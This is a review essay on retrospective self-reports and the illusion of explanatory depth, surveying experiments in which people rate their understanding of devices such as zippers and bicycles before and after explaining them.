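# Retrospective self-reports and the overestimation of understanding of complex systems

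## Two things a person can get wrong when reporting afterwards

A retrospective report is a person's account of their own thinking after a task is over. Psychologists use these reports to study how people solve problems, and designers use them to find out where a product confuses its users. People often also rate how well they understand what they were working with. Both the reports and the ratings are prone to known errors. People forget part of how they reasoned and reconstruct other parts, and they usually rate their understanding higher than their explanations or test results justify.

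A woman has just taught a friend a board game, and a researcher asks her what she was thinking when she explained the trading rule and how well she understood it. The first question is about a process, her thoughts from a few minutes ago, and the second is about a level, how much she knew. She can get either one wrong and the other right. She might correctly remember wondering whether to lay out the cards first, but rate her understanding of the rule at six out of seven although she has the rule wrong. Or she might rate her understanding accurately, as a quiz confirms, but say she began with the cards because beginners need something concrete, when she actually did so because they were on top of the box.

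Researchers have run sessions much like this one. In *Retrospective video recall for analyzing cognitive processes in naturalistic explanations*, Lazarov, Schaffer and colleagues describe three projects that recorded pairs of people explaining board games face to face and afterwards had participants comment on the video. *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues* (2026) uses a collection of such recordings in which the listeners labelled their own state from moment to moment as understanding, partial understanding, non-understanding or misunderstanding. Listeners use these labels to report their level of understanding, but misunderstanding differs from the others because a listener who misunderstands a rule believes at that moment that she understands it. She can mark the misunderstanding only if she has since learned better;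 otherwise she will mark that moment as understanding.

The two answers also need different checks, and it is easier to show that a rating is wrong than that an account of someone's thinking is. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as the ability to handle a thing successfully, predict what it will do, or explain it. He separates this ability from the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something, which can be present without the ability or missing when the ability is there. A rating therefore amounts to a claim about what a person can do, and a criterion test, meaning an independent measure of understanding, can check it. Reports of thinking have no equally good check. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, point out that the ideal would be a complete and accurate record of the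 thoughts themselves, which nobody has. Researchers instead use eye movements or the moves people make in a puzzle, which carry less detail than speech does.

### Understanding what a thing does and understanding how it does it

"How well do you understand it?" can ask about mechanistic or functional understanding, and this ambiguity affects everything measured later. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, distinguish explanations in terms of parts and the causal processes between them from explanations in terms of functions and goals. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how a system's parts interact to produce what it does, while functional understanding is knowing what the system is for and how to use it. In the board game, a player with functional understanding knows that trading gets her the cards she lacks and how to make a trade. With mechanistic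 understanding, she also knows how trades change the supply of cards, how the supply limits what each player can build, and why a generous early trade can lose her the game.

Ylikoski gives the example of a personal computer. Most people use the software without understanding how the machine works inside, but they do understand something about their computer. If such a person rates her understanding as high and then fails a test on hardware, part of the gap between her rating and her score may come from ambiguity in the question, since she may have rated how well she understands the computer as a user.

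The two sorts of understanding differ most in complex systems. These systems have many interacting parts, hide much of their mechanism, and have effects that feed back on their causes after a delay. Few things have all of these features to the same degree. A door lock hides its mechanism but responds at once. A shower with a long pipe looks simpler but is harder to control. The bather turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and some seconds later gets water that is far too hot. The delay makes it easy to miss that she is causing the temperature she is reacting to. People can use a shower well enough for years without being able to explain how this happens.

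### Reports during the task and reports after it

A person gives a concurrent report by speaking while doing the task, which most researchers call thinking aloud. People give a retrospective report after the task, either from memory alone or with help. In *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, a review of studies with users of software and other products, Hertzum (2024) notes that the most common help is a video of the person's own performance, sometimes with a trace of where they were looking. An account given while watching such a recording is a replay-cued report, also called video recall, stimulated recall or cued retrospective reporting.

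Reports given during a task and reports given afterwards have different typical faults. Having to talk during a task may change how a person does it, an effect called reactivity. Russo and colleagues distinguish between changes in the person's thinking, which may alter the result, and slowing down, which seldom matters to the conclusions. A retrospective report comes too late to disturb the task in this way, although people who know in advance that they will be questioned may already behave differently.

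The veridicality of a retrospective report is how closely it matches the thinking that took place. A person can reduce it by omitting thoughts they had or inventing thoughts they didn't have. Russo and colleagues regard inventions as usually worse than omissions. An omission leaves a gap in the report, but an invented thought gets analyzed as if it were real because nothing distinguishes it from the others.

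### What a person is able to report

The most influential account of why reports succeed or fail comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). The paper presents a deliberately simple model of memory that uses only assumptions most theories of the time shared. Ericsson and Simon developed the model further in 1984.

Sensory stores hold information from the eyes and ears very briefly. People recognize some of it by matching it to patterns in long-term memory, which can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no record of the intermediate steps to report. Whatever the person attends to then enters short-term memory, which has room for only a few familiar items, perhaps four. A person can speak an item directly while it is there, but a shift of attention can wipe it out within seconds. Some of this information passes into long-term memory, but slowly. Ericsson and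 Simon estimate that assembling and storing one new item takes eight to ten seconds of processing. Once a thought has left short-term memory, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory to report it. She may fail to find it, or she may retrieve something similar from another occasion.

Mental arithmetic shows what a person can report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head holds several things in short-term memory at various moments, including the 45, the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765. She could say any of these aloud. Someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 in one step and has nothing further to report. Practice turns more of a task into single steps like this, so a beginner can sometimes report what an expert no longer can. But Ericsson and Simon (1998) observed in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts who think aloud still voice a good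 deal of planning and evaluation.

On this model, a report may lack a thought because the person never attended to the information. She may also have had it in mind but not said it, which happens most when the task is demanding, or have been unable to retrieve it afterwards. A thought's absence from the report is therefore weak evidence that she never had it. The woman with the board game may have noticed her friend frown and changed course because of it, but remember neither by the time the researcher asks.

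### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

Ericsson and Simon sorted reports by how much work it takes to turn a thought into speech. Level 1 takes almost none, because the thought is already in words or numbers. As a warm-up exercise, they recommended multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, which typically produces fragments such as "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," and eventually "seven twenty." Anyone who works through the multiplication can place each fragment (six times four is 24, which gives the carried 2), but the speaker is not trying to make sense to a listener. Under their model, speaking at Level 1 should change neither the course nor the speed of the thinking.

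At Level 2 the thought is in a form other than words, such as a picture, and the speaker has to find words for it. Ericsson and Simon's main example is a 1973 experiment by Karpf. His participants saw slides with pairs of letters that differed in shape, size, colour, border and other respects, and had to work out which single feature marked the correct letter. Forty people thought aloud and twenty worked in silence. The two groups solved about equally many problems, but those who thought aloud took around 50 percent longer because they had to find the words.

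Level 3 covers reports that require people to select, infer or produce something that was not already in their attention. Drivers who must name every hazard they perceive, for example, have to keep sorting their thoughts into hazards and other things. Giving reasons takes even more work. In a 1962 experiment, Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from peg to peg, and required some of them to state a reason for every move. Those people found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards, because having to find a reason made them plan. When Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971, a group told to state its reasons silently improved just as much as the group that spoke, so talking itself was not the cause.

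The line between harmless and disruptive talk is less clear than Ericsson and Simon's model suggests. Russo and colleagues gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared their accuracy when silent with their accuracy when thinking aloud, under instructions to report their thoughts but not explain them. Accuracy did not change reliably on anagrams or picture puzzles. It fell by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, which is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's warning that speaking would disturb tasks that load short-term memory heavily. The fourth task, choosing the better of two simple gambles, met the model's conditions for safe reporting, yet thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 points. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test for reactivity each time rather than rely on theory to rule it out. According to Hertzum, most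 studies still find that plain thinking aloud slows people down without otherwise changing how well they do, so the model remains a reasonable first guess.

### Why "explain why you did that" belongs to Level 3

In the model, asking people for their reasons gives them a different task from asking for slightly more detail. People often act without any reason passing through short-term memory, so they have to produce one when asked. They also have to make it clear to somebody else, which, as Ericsson and Simon describe it, means unpacking compressed thoughts, settling what each word refers to, and correcting themselves along the way. People doing this gradually shift towards orderly strategies that are easy to describe.

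During a task, this extra work can change what the person does next, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi. After the task, it can no longer affect performance, but it can distort the report by mixing newly produced thoughts with remembered ones. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994), a handbook for researchers, singles out questions of the form "Why did you do X instead of Y?" for this reason, since the person may never have considered Y. Usability testers routinely ask such questions anyway; Hertzum quotes one who asks a user why he pressed the enter key. They want to improve the product, and a plausible reason may help even if the user didn't have it in mind when he pressed the key.

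People asked why they did something don't always invent a reason. If the woman did think "cards first, or he'll be lost" at the time, she may remember it. But a remembered reason and an invented one can sound alike. Ericsson and Simon suggest judging an answer by how much of it the question supplied. Answering "yes" to "did you have a subgoal?" is weak evidence, because anyone can say it without consulting memory. A specific subgoal that the person mentions unasked, and that fits her moves, is much stronger evidence.

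The rating question has a similar weakness. Unless she judged her own grasp of the trading rule while explaining it, she has no such judgement to remember. She forms one when the researcher asks, based on whatever comes to mind. According to Ylikoski, the feeling that guides her gives no direct access to the knowledge she is asked to rate.

What she has done just before rating herself also matters. In experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which Ylikoski summarizes, people first rated how well they understood the workings of various devices and then tried to explain them. People typically overrate themselves before they try to explain, and the attempt usually lowers their rating. The belief that one can explain more than one actually can is called the illusion of explanatory depth. The woman with the board game has already done some explaining when the researcher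 asks for her rating, while her friend has only listened. If both say six out of seven, she has at least partly tested her rating, though a person can teach a game without ever having to say how its rules affect one another.

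## Rating one's understanding before and after explaining

Most later researchers have copied or shortened the procedure Rozenblit and Keil used in their experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, published in 2002. Participants rate their understanding of the same item several times, with a new test of their knowledge between ratings, so the researcher can see when their ratings change.

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 by studying worked examples. One example used words and pictures to show what a person would know about a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and wrote explanations of four of them, according to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024).

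The instructions for the explanation leave little room for vagueness. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, adapted them and told participants to state exactly how each step causes the next, without gaps. Someone who has just rated her understanding of zippers a five can easily write that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together. She then has to explain why the teeth stay together after the slider moves on, and why the same slider pulls them apart on its way back. Many people stop writing at this point. Participants then rate their understanding of zippers again.

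The researcher then asks a diagnostic question that only someone who knows the mechanism can answer. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, ran the full sequence with a zipper and a hand-operated air pump, and asked how pulling the pump's handle gets air into the chamber. Participants rated themselves a third time after answering. They then read a short expert explanation and gave two more ratings, one for how well they had understood the device before reading and one for how well they understood it now. The first of these can fall while the second rises, because a good explanation can show readers how little they knew while also teaching them the mechanism.

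Researchers often express the drop in ratings after explaining as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Gaviria and Corredor report that Johnson and colleagues estimated d at 0.49 from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, which means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation.

Wilson and Marsh had 51 students explain five devices and used only the ratings from just before and just after each explanation. The average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54, a modest drop in scale points, but the changes varied a lot between students and devices. For the zipper, 65 percent of the students lowered their rating and 16 percent raised it. For the flush toilet, 39 percent lowered it and 31 percent raised it, and the average did not change reliably. Writing an explanation evidently reminds some people of things they do know. Wilson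 calculated from the same data that the effect ranged from d = 0.37 for the can opener to d = 0.83 for a car's ignition system, so any single estimate of the illusion's size depends a good deal on which devices the researcher picked.

### Mechanisms, facts, procedures and film plots

Rozenblit and Keil also tried their method on knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (how to cook pasta) and narratives (the plots of films). According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop in ratings disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and plots.

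This comparison changes the topic but keeps the procedure the same. If people simply marked themselves down after any test, or were equally overconfident about everything, their ratings for cooking pasta would fall too. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people have a specific illusion of understanding causal mechanisms, on top of ordinary overconfidence.

Later results have made the boundary between topics that show a drop in self-rated understanding after explaining and topics that don't less clear. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues point out in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that researchers have found the drop for topics without much mechanical structure, such as how to administer a flat tax. Meyers also found it for the plots of familiar films in his doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), but not for common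 procedures, which remain the best-supported exception.

Candice Mills and Frank Keil studied the illusion in children in 2004. Gaviria and Corredor count their study among those that found it in children. An adult's long familiarity with household devices therefore can't be the whole explanation. Meyers and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that the illusion doesn't extend to procedures. Mills and Keil thought that participants realize they don't know the mechanism as they try to explain it.

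### Drawing a bicycle

If a person rates her understanding lower after explaining something, the drop shows that she changed her mind, but not how much she knew. Finding that out requires comparing her rating with her performance, as the psychologist Rebecca Lawson did in 2006 with bicycles.

Lawson asked prospective psychology students, their parents and undergraduates at the University of Liverpool to rate their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7. They then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch, picked the correct version of each part from four pictures, and rated themselves again. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. Some people joined the front and back wheels with a rigid frame, which makes steering impossible. Others put the pedals where they could not drive the chain. The most common mistake in the drawings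 was to loop the chain around both wheels, which would require it to stretch whenever the rider turned.

Of 81 people who did not know what Lawson was testing, 44 percent made at least one such mistake in their drawing. She told another 94 to think about what the pedals and the chain do before they drew, and 60 percent of them made one. Lawson attributes most of the increase to the larger share of women in that group, since women made about three times as many errors as men. Poor drawing skills explain few of the errors, because people did almost as badly when they only had to choose a picture. The task was not unreasonably hard, because only 9 percent of 68 cycling enthusiasts made a drawing error, as did 16 percent of 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they drew.

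The non-experts' average rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.5 in the group without a hint and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the group with one, and neither change was statistically significant. By the usual measure, these people had almost no illusion about bicycles, yet about half of them had just drawn one that would not work properly.

Participants got no feedback during the task that their drawings were wrong. Someone who draws a bicycle chain around both wheels has no obvious reason to think less of her knowledge, because the drawing looks finished. A drop in ratings can therefore reflect only the overestimation that people notice themselves. We can't calculate from Lawson's results how many points people overrated themselves by, because nobody has established what rating someone who misplaces the chain should give. But the results do show that a small drop is poor evidence that people judged their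 understanding well.

### Explaining a zipper lowers ratings for snow

In the usual procedure, people re-rate only the items they have explained, so for years researchers had little evidence about what happened to ratings of the other items. In three preregistered experiments, Meyers and colleagues had each participant rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and then re-rate all six.

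The first experiment had 240 online participants and used six devices, including a zipper, a helicopter and a quartz watch. The second used the same devices but added a group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, a task that took effort but required no causal thinking. For the third experiment, Meyers and colleagues kept the zipper and the speedometer and added two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration).

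| Experiment | What people re-rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Items they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Items they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All items, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
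| 3 | Items they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All items, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood snow. Even people who only copied a text lowered their ratings a little, so part of the drop comes from rating things twice. After subtracting that part, the drop in the second experiment was 0.17 points for the explained item and 0.25 for the others. In the third, it was 0.06 and 0.27. On these figures, very little of the drop in the third experiment came from what people discovered about the particular item they explained.

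Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better. Each person explained only one item, and the results varied widely between items. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item higher afterward, which reduced the average drop for explained items. The groups were also uneven, with 119 people explaining and 145 copying, possibly because some of the less reflective participants gave up when they had to write an explanation. Meyers and colleagues doubt that this produced the result, because the effects were smaller in the experiment with more dropouts.

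In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, Wilson and Marsh (2024) had 74 students rate their understanding of 12 household devices, explain six of them and then re-rate all 12. The average rating across all the devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Ratings for the explained and unexplained devices started at the same level, but those for the unexplained devices ended up lower. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people overgeneralize from their failures to explain.

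The order of events offers a simpler explanation for at least some of that difference. The students re-rated each explained device straight after explaining it, but did not re-rate the unexplained ones until they had finished all six explanations, so any discouragement had more time to build up. The experiment also lacked a group that explained nothing, which is needed to measure the effect of rating twice. In an earlier dissertation by Scott Roeder, which Wilson discusses, ratings dropped less for unexplained items than for explained ones. There is good evidence that the doubt spreads to unexplained items, but it is still unclear whether it lowers their ratings as much as those of explained items.

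### What else could lower the second rating

Ratings may drop because people discover a gap in their knowledge, or because they lose confidence in general, as the results for unexplained items suggest, or both. A rating can also fall when neither has happened, because the person interprets the question differently the second time or gives the answer she thinks the experimenter wants.

People who hear the same question twice may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was too high. People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves, even if nothing happens before they answer it again. The text-copying groups show how much these tendencies can lower ratings without any explaining. In the second experiment by Meyers and colleagues, the tendencies account for about half of the drop. Much of this literature lacks such a group and so probably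 overstates the effect of explaining.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, is a weaker explanation for the drop than it may seem, although some researchers accept it. Regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it should leave a group's average roughly unchanged. It could lower the average only if the researcher had selected items or people with unusually high first ratings.

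Compliance can't easily account for the whole drop either. People who rate their understanding of how to cook pasta twice don't lower their rating the second time. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked some participants to explain how a policy would work and others to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining undermined the illusion but listing reasons did not, although both tasks involved writing. The speedometer and snow results also count against compliance. Participants who felt obliged to lower all their ratings would presumably have started with the item they had just explained, yet these participants raised their rating for that item and lowered the others.

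This evidence doesn't rule out a subtler kind of compliance. Someone who knows her explanation was poor may lower her second rating to avoid looking foolish. Wilson adds that Meyers and colleagues put all six items on one page for the second rating, which encourages people to compare them. In her own experiment with Marsh, people saw the items one at a time and their ratings of the unexplained items still fell, so the drop doesn't require a shared page.

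The possibility that people interpret the question differently after explaining has better support. People who ask "how does this work?" often want instructions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker, who wants to know which button to press and has no interest in radio waves. If people rate their functional understanding first and their mechanistic understanding later, the second rating will be lower even if both are accurate.

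Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested with 83 students whether ambiguous wording contributes to the drop in ratings after explaining. Half of the conditions used Rozenblit and Keil's original wording, which asks how well people feel they understand each item. The other half told students to rate how well they understood the device's physical and mechanical workings. The more specific wording made the drop much smaller (d = 0.60 for the difference), eliminating it for the air pump and reducing it for the zipper. This is good evidence that some of the drop comes from ambiguous wording, but because the study used only two devices, it is weak evidence about how much.

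The experiments by Meyers and colleagues allow a rough check. In the first, they did not define understanding, but in the second, they told participants before both ratings to consider whether they could give an unbroken causal chain from start to finish. The first ratings for the same six devices averaged 3.99 without this instruction and 3.47 with it. Different people took part in each experiment, so the half-point difference may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if the instruction led people to judge how well they knew the mechanism from the start. Ratings still fell by a similar amount after participants explained the devices, by 0.36 points with the instruction and 0.39 without it.

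A stricter standard could explain why ratings also fall for items people did not explain. After learning what a full explanation of a zipper requires, a person may hold her knowledge of snow to the same standard. The resulting drop in ratings would look like a general loss of confidence. But a stricter standard should lower every rating, and people who explained speedometers raised their rating for speedometers while lowering their other ratings.

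Changes in people's opinions also count against the idea that they rate their understanding lower after explaining only because they reinterpret the word "understanding". In an earlier experiment that Meyers and colleagues describe, participants learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. Those who had first failed to explain something moved their opinions further towards the economists than towards the public. This happened even when they had tried to explain a helicopter or city recycling, which were unrelated to the issue. People who had only reinterpreted the word would have had no reason to defer to economists.

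### What in an explanation lowers the rating

If people lower their ratings because they have discovered a gap, those who write worse explanations should lower them more. Wilson and Marsh tested this in 2023 with their 51 students. After all the explaining and re-rating, the students estimated what percentage of the possible information they had produced for each device. They also rated whether they had included the big, important parts and the small details, and how accurate they had been. Two coders independently counted the causal links in each explanation, where a causal link is one part acting on another, such as "the user clamps down on the handles". The average explanation had about four.

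A lower estimate of completeness, a stronger sense that big parts were missing, and fewer causal links each predicted a larger drop in students' ratings of their understanding. In Wilson and Marsh's final model, a completeness estimate 20 percentage points lower predicted an additional drop of almost half a point, other things being equal. Five fewer causal links predicted a further drop of 0.3 points. Missing small details made no difference.

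Students' confidence that their explanations were correct did not predict how much they lowered their ratings either, after controlling for the other measures. People seem to check an explanation for gaps more than for mistakes, which may be why Lawson's participants kept their ratings the same. The bicycles they drew had a chain, pedals and a frame, and were wrong only in how these fitted together.

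The direction of cause is uncertain because the students judged the completeness of their explanations after re-rating themselves, and they could not look back at what they had written. A student who had just cut her rating from five to three might have called her explanation incomplete to be consistent. The count of causal links doesn't have this problem, since outsiders made it from the text. It was a weaker predictor, but both it and the estimate of completeness held up when Wilson and Marsh repeated the analysis in 2024. The students' sense that big parts were missing did not hold up reliably.

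To improve students' explanations, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some of them to list things closely related to the device and describe how each was similar to it and different from it. They expected this to bring causal knowledge to mind and so keep the students' later ratings of their understanding higher. Instead, these students' ratings fell further than the other students' ratings (d = 0.45), mainly for the zipper.

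### Two effects at once

How well people explained a device predicted how much their rating of their own understanding of it dropped. In their 2024 experiment, Wilson and Marsh found no reliable link between explanation quality and the drop in ratings for devices people had not explained. People who explained can openers and toilets poorly did not clearly lose more confidence in their understanding of toasters than people who explained them well.

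That difference is the main reason to think that explaining has two separate effects, as Meyers argues in his thesis. In his two-effects model, a person who fails to explain something sees the gaps in what she knows about it, and also feels less knowledgeable about most other things. The first effect depends on what she wrote, while the second seems to come from failing at all.

Meyers supports the model with six preregistered experiments and an analysis in which ChatGPT scored the quality of the explanations. The more a person's belief about her understanding exceeded the quality of her explanation, the more her rating dropped from the first to the second, but only for items she had explained. This fits the model, but it may partly result from how the drop and the gap between belief and quality are calculated. If the first rating is also the measure of belief, a person who starts high will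 tend to have both a large drop and a large gap, whatever she discovers while writing.

Wilson and Marsh's failure to find a link for unexplained devices is not conclusive either. They analyzed data from 69 students and had to average the quality of each student's six explanations. The estimate for felt completeness was in the same direction as for explained devices, about half as strong, and narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger study might find that people who explain badly lose more confidence about explained and unexplained devices alike, which would make the two effects harder to separate.

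Meyers describes both effects as temporary. Wilson brought participants back after a week and found that their ratings were still partly lowered, both for devices they had explained and for devices new to the experiment, as one would expect if some of the loss of confidence was general. Another round of explaining lowered the ratings again, by more than the first round had.

Procedures are the hardest case for the model. When Meyers mixed common procedures in with the items from his earlier experiments, participants' ratings did not drop. One possible reason is that people who can easily explain some of the items never get the feeling of failure that would lower their ratings for the others. But in an unpublished 2015 study that Meyers and colleagues discuss, Roeder and Leif Nelson had people explain how to boil an egg. Hardly anyone fails at that, but participants' ratings for unrelated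 things still fell about as much as if they had explained something difficult.

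## Why the first rating is too high

People rate their understanding of a device far too quickly to review what they know about it. In the first experiment of *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, students rated 41 devices and then took three other tests. The median student finished everything in under 16 minutes, so spent at most about 23 seconds rating each device. Gaviria and Corredor cite memory research in which people judge what they know from cues, such as how easily something comes to mind, rather than by searching their memory exhaustively. Beliefs can also act as cues. In one experiment they describe, people who had come to believe that a word's colour affected how they processed it changed their predictions of what they would remember, although colour didn't affect what they remembered.

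People rate their understanding too high when a cue makes them feel they know more than they do. Researchers have proposed several such cues, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Many of the studies also measured only the drop from the first rating to the second, which a cue could increase by lowering the second rating without raising the first.

### Knowing what the thing is for

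Functional understanding is the cue with the most direct evidence. Zemla and Corral suggest that people asked a hard question about a mechanism instead answer an easier one about what the device does and how to use it. They asked 329 students "How well do you understand how a ___ works?" and showed them a photograph of each device. Half of the students saw the device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood up, a stapler in six pieces or a dismantled pen.

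The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Students who saw whole devices gave higher ratings to 40 of the 41, and both groups rated the spray bottle about the same. Changing the photograph therefore changed the average rating by more than a point, while Wilson and Marsh's students lowered their ratings by only about 0.7 points after writing explanations.

The photographs may have given people new information as well as directing their attention to mechanism. A student who sees a spring she didn't know was in a stapler learns that she doesn't fully understand staplers, and she would be right to lower her rating whichever kind of understanding she had in mind. Zemla and Corral removed this problem in a second experiment with 381 students and no pictures. With each rating, one group also judged whether a statement about something's purpose was true or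 false, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another group judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the statements concerned the 41 devices being rated. A third group only rated the devices.

| What students judged alongside each rating | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Statements about mechanisms | 4.84 |
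| Statements about functions | 5.10 |
| Nothing | 5.11 |

Students who thought about functions gave almost exactly the same ratings as those who judged no statements. One would expect this if people think about function by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into the lack of a difference. Thinking about mechanisms lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, much less than the photographs did. Much of the effect in the first experiment may therefore have come from what the photographs revealed.

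Even the quarter of a point has another possible explanation. The statements about mechanisms were harder, so students may have felt less competent after struggling with them. Zemla and Corral reply that ratings tended to fall most for the same devices in both experiments (r = 0.32), which a general loss of confidence would not predict. But the correlation is modest and compares two different sets of students. Meyers and colleagues also found that people who try to explain a zipper lower their ratings for snow, so a loss of confidence that spreads to unrelated things is a serious possibility. Zemla and Corral suggest testing this by giving people difficult maths problems and seeing whether their ratings fall by as much.

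Studies that reworded the question also support the functional account. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla (2010) asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. The second group gave lower first ratings and changed them less after explaining. This result agrees with what Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found when they asked students about physical and mechanical workings, and it doesn't depend on a photograph or a hard quiz.

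In Rozenblit and Keil's original data, people gave higher first ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. This counts against the idea that seeing parts lowers ratings by making people think about mechanism, which predicts lower ratings for bicycles than for televisions. Zemla and Corral answer that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may actually understand them better. Their own experiment avoids this problem because it compares each device with itself.

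Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people mistake being able to see a mechanism for knowing how it works, which could also be true. Someone who sees a bicycle chain every day may never notice that she doesn't know where it runs, but in a photograph of a dismantled stapler she notices pieces she has never seen.

Confusion between function and mechanism also can't explain every inflated rating, because people lower their ratings after trying to explain earthquakes and tides, which have no function. Rozenblit and Keil found a somewhat larger drop for devices than for natural phenomena, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and concluded that this confusion was a small factor. Their main explanation was that people have a rough causal picture of many things and mistake it for a detailed one. In Gaviria and Corredor's example, a person may know which natural disasters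 are associated with climate change and assume that she could also explain how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

### Thinking in abstract terms

Alter and his colleagues reworded the question about pens with a broader explanation in mind. They proposed that people think about things too abstractly when they rate their own understanding. Someone who thinks of a car as a way to get to work doesn't notice the gaps in their understanding of it until they think about the pistons and the crankshaft.

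To test this, they asked some participants to explain why they do everyday things, such as driving a car, getting dressed or backing up a computer, and asked others to explain how they do them. Saying why should make people think more abstractly. The task changed how far ratings fell after participants explained a device, but it made no difference to their first ratings, which is a problem for an account of why people start out too high. Zemla and Corral offer two possible reasons. People who say how they drive a car describe a procedure, not a mechanism, and all of the participants had already seen a worked example of a mechanistic explanation, which may have made clear to them what the question meant.

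The evidence that abstract thinking affects the drop has also weakened. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) examined the distribution of the p-values from the six key tests that Alter and his colleagues reported. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Significant p-values tend to cluster near zero when an effect is real, and just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked. The six p-values were spread more evenly than expected even from studies with only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect.

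Körner and colleagues then tested for the link themselves. They had participants choose between an abstract and a concrete description of each of 25 activities. Making a list, for instance, could be "getting organized" or "writing things down". The correlation between abstract choices and the drop in ratings was −0.07 among 202 people, mostly students, and between −0.04 and 0.04 among 242 older adults.

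Six p-values are not many, and the questionnaire about list-making did not repeat the original experiments. But the theory behind those experiments is also in some doubt. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them, for example in time or in social terms. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports four tests of the theory, run across many laboratories, which gave it only limited support. These tests examined what makes people think abstractly, so they don't directly show how abstract thinking affects ratings. Still, there is now little reason to count abstract thinking among the causes of high first ratings.

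### Familiar things and vivid pictures

Most adults have used thousands of zippers and recognize one instantly. Psychologists call this ease of perceiving or thinking about something processing fluency, and many suspect that people mistake it for understanding. People can remember even very familiar objects poorly. When Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams (1979) asked people to draw a US penny, the drawings left out important features and misplaced others. When people saw 15 drawings of pennies, only one of them correct, fewer than half picked the right one. These results don't show that familiarity raises people's ratings of their own understanding.

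Better evidence comes from experiments that make material more vivid without making it more informative. In one described by Zemla and Corral, people read about neuroscience findings, and those who saw images of brain activation rated their understanding higher than those who saw a bar graph with the same information. In another, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could safely land one themselves than people who hadn't watched it, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

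Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien (2018) reported a similar effect in *Easier Seen Than Done*, where merely watching others perform a skill made viewers think they had acquired some of it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that moving pictures may also be one reason viewers of explainer videos overrate what they have learned.

The pilot video is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it may seem, because landing a plane is a procedure. The viewers rated whether they could do it, not whether they knew why flaps slow a plane down. The case is still interesting because people judge their knowledge of everyday procedures quite well. Someone who has cooked pasta a hundred times knows from experience how it tends to go, but a person who has never flown a plane has no such experience to draw on, so a few minutes of video may greatly affect their rating.

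Pictures don't always raise ratings. Zemla and Corral's photographs of exposed parts contained more visual detail than the photographs of whole devices, but people who saw the exposed parts gave lower ratings. The effect seems to depend on whether a picture makes people feel they have seen how something works or shows them parts they can't explain.

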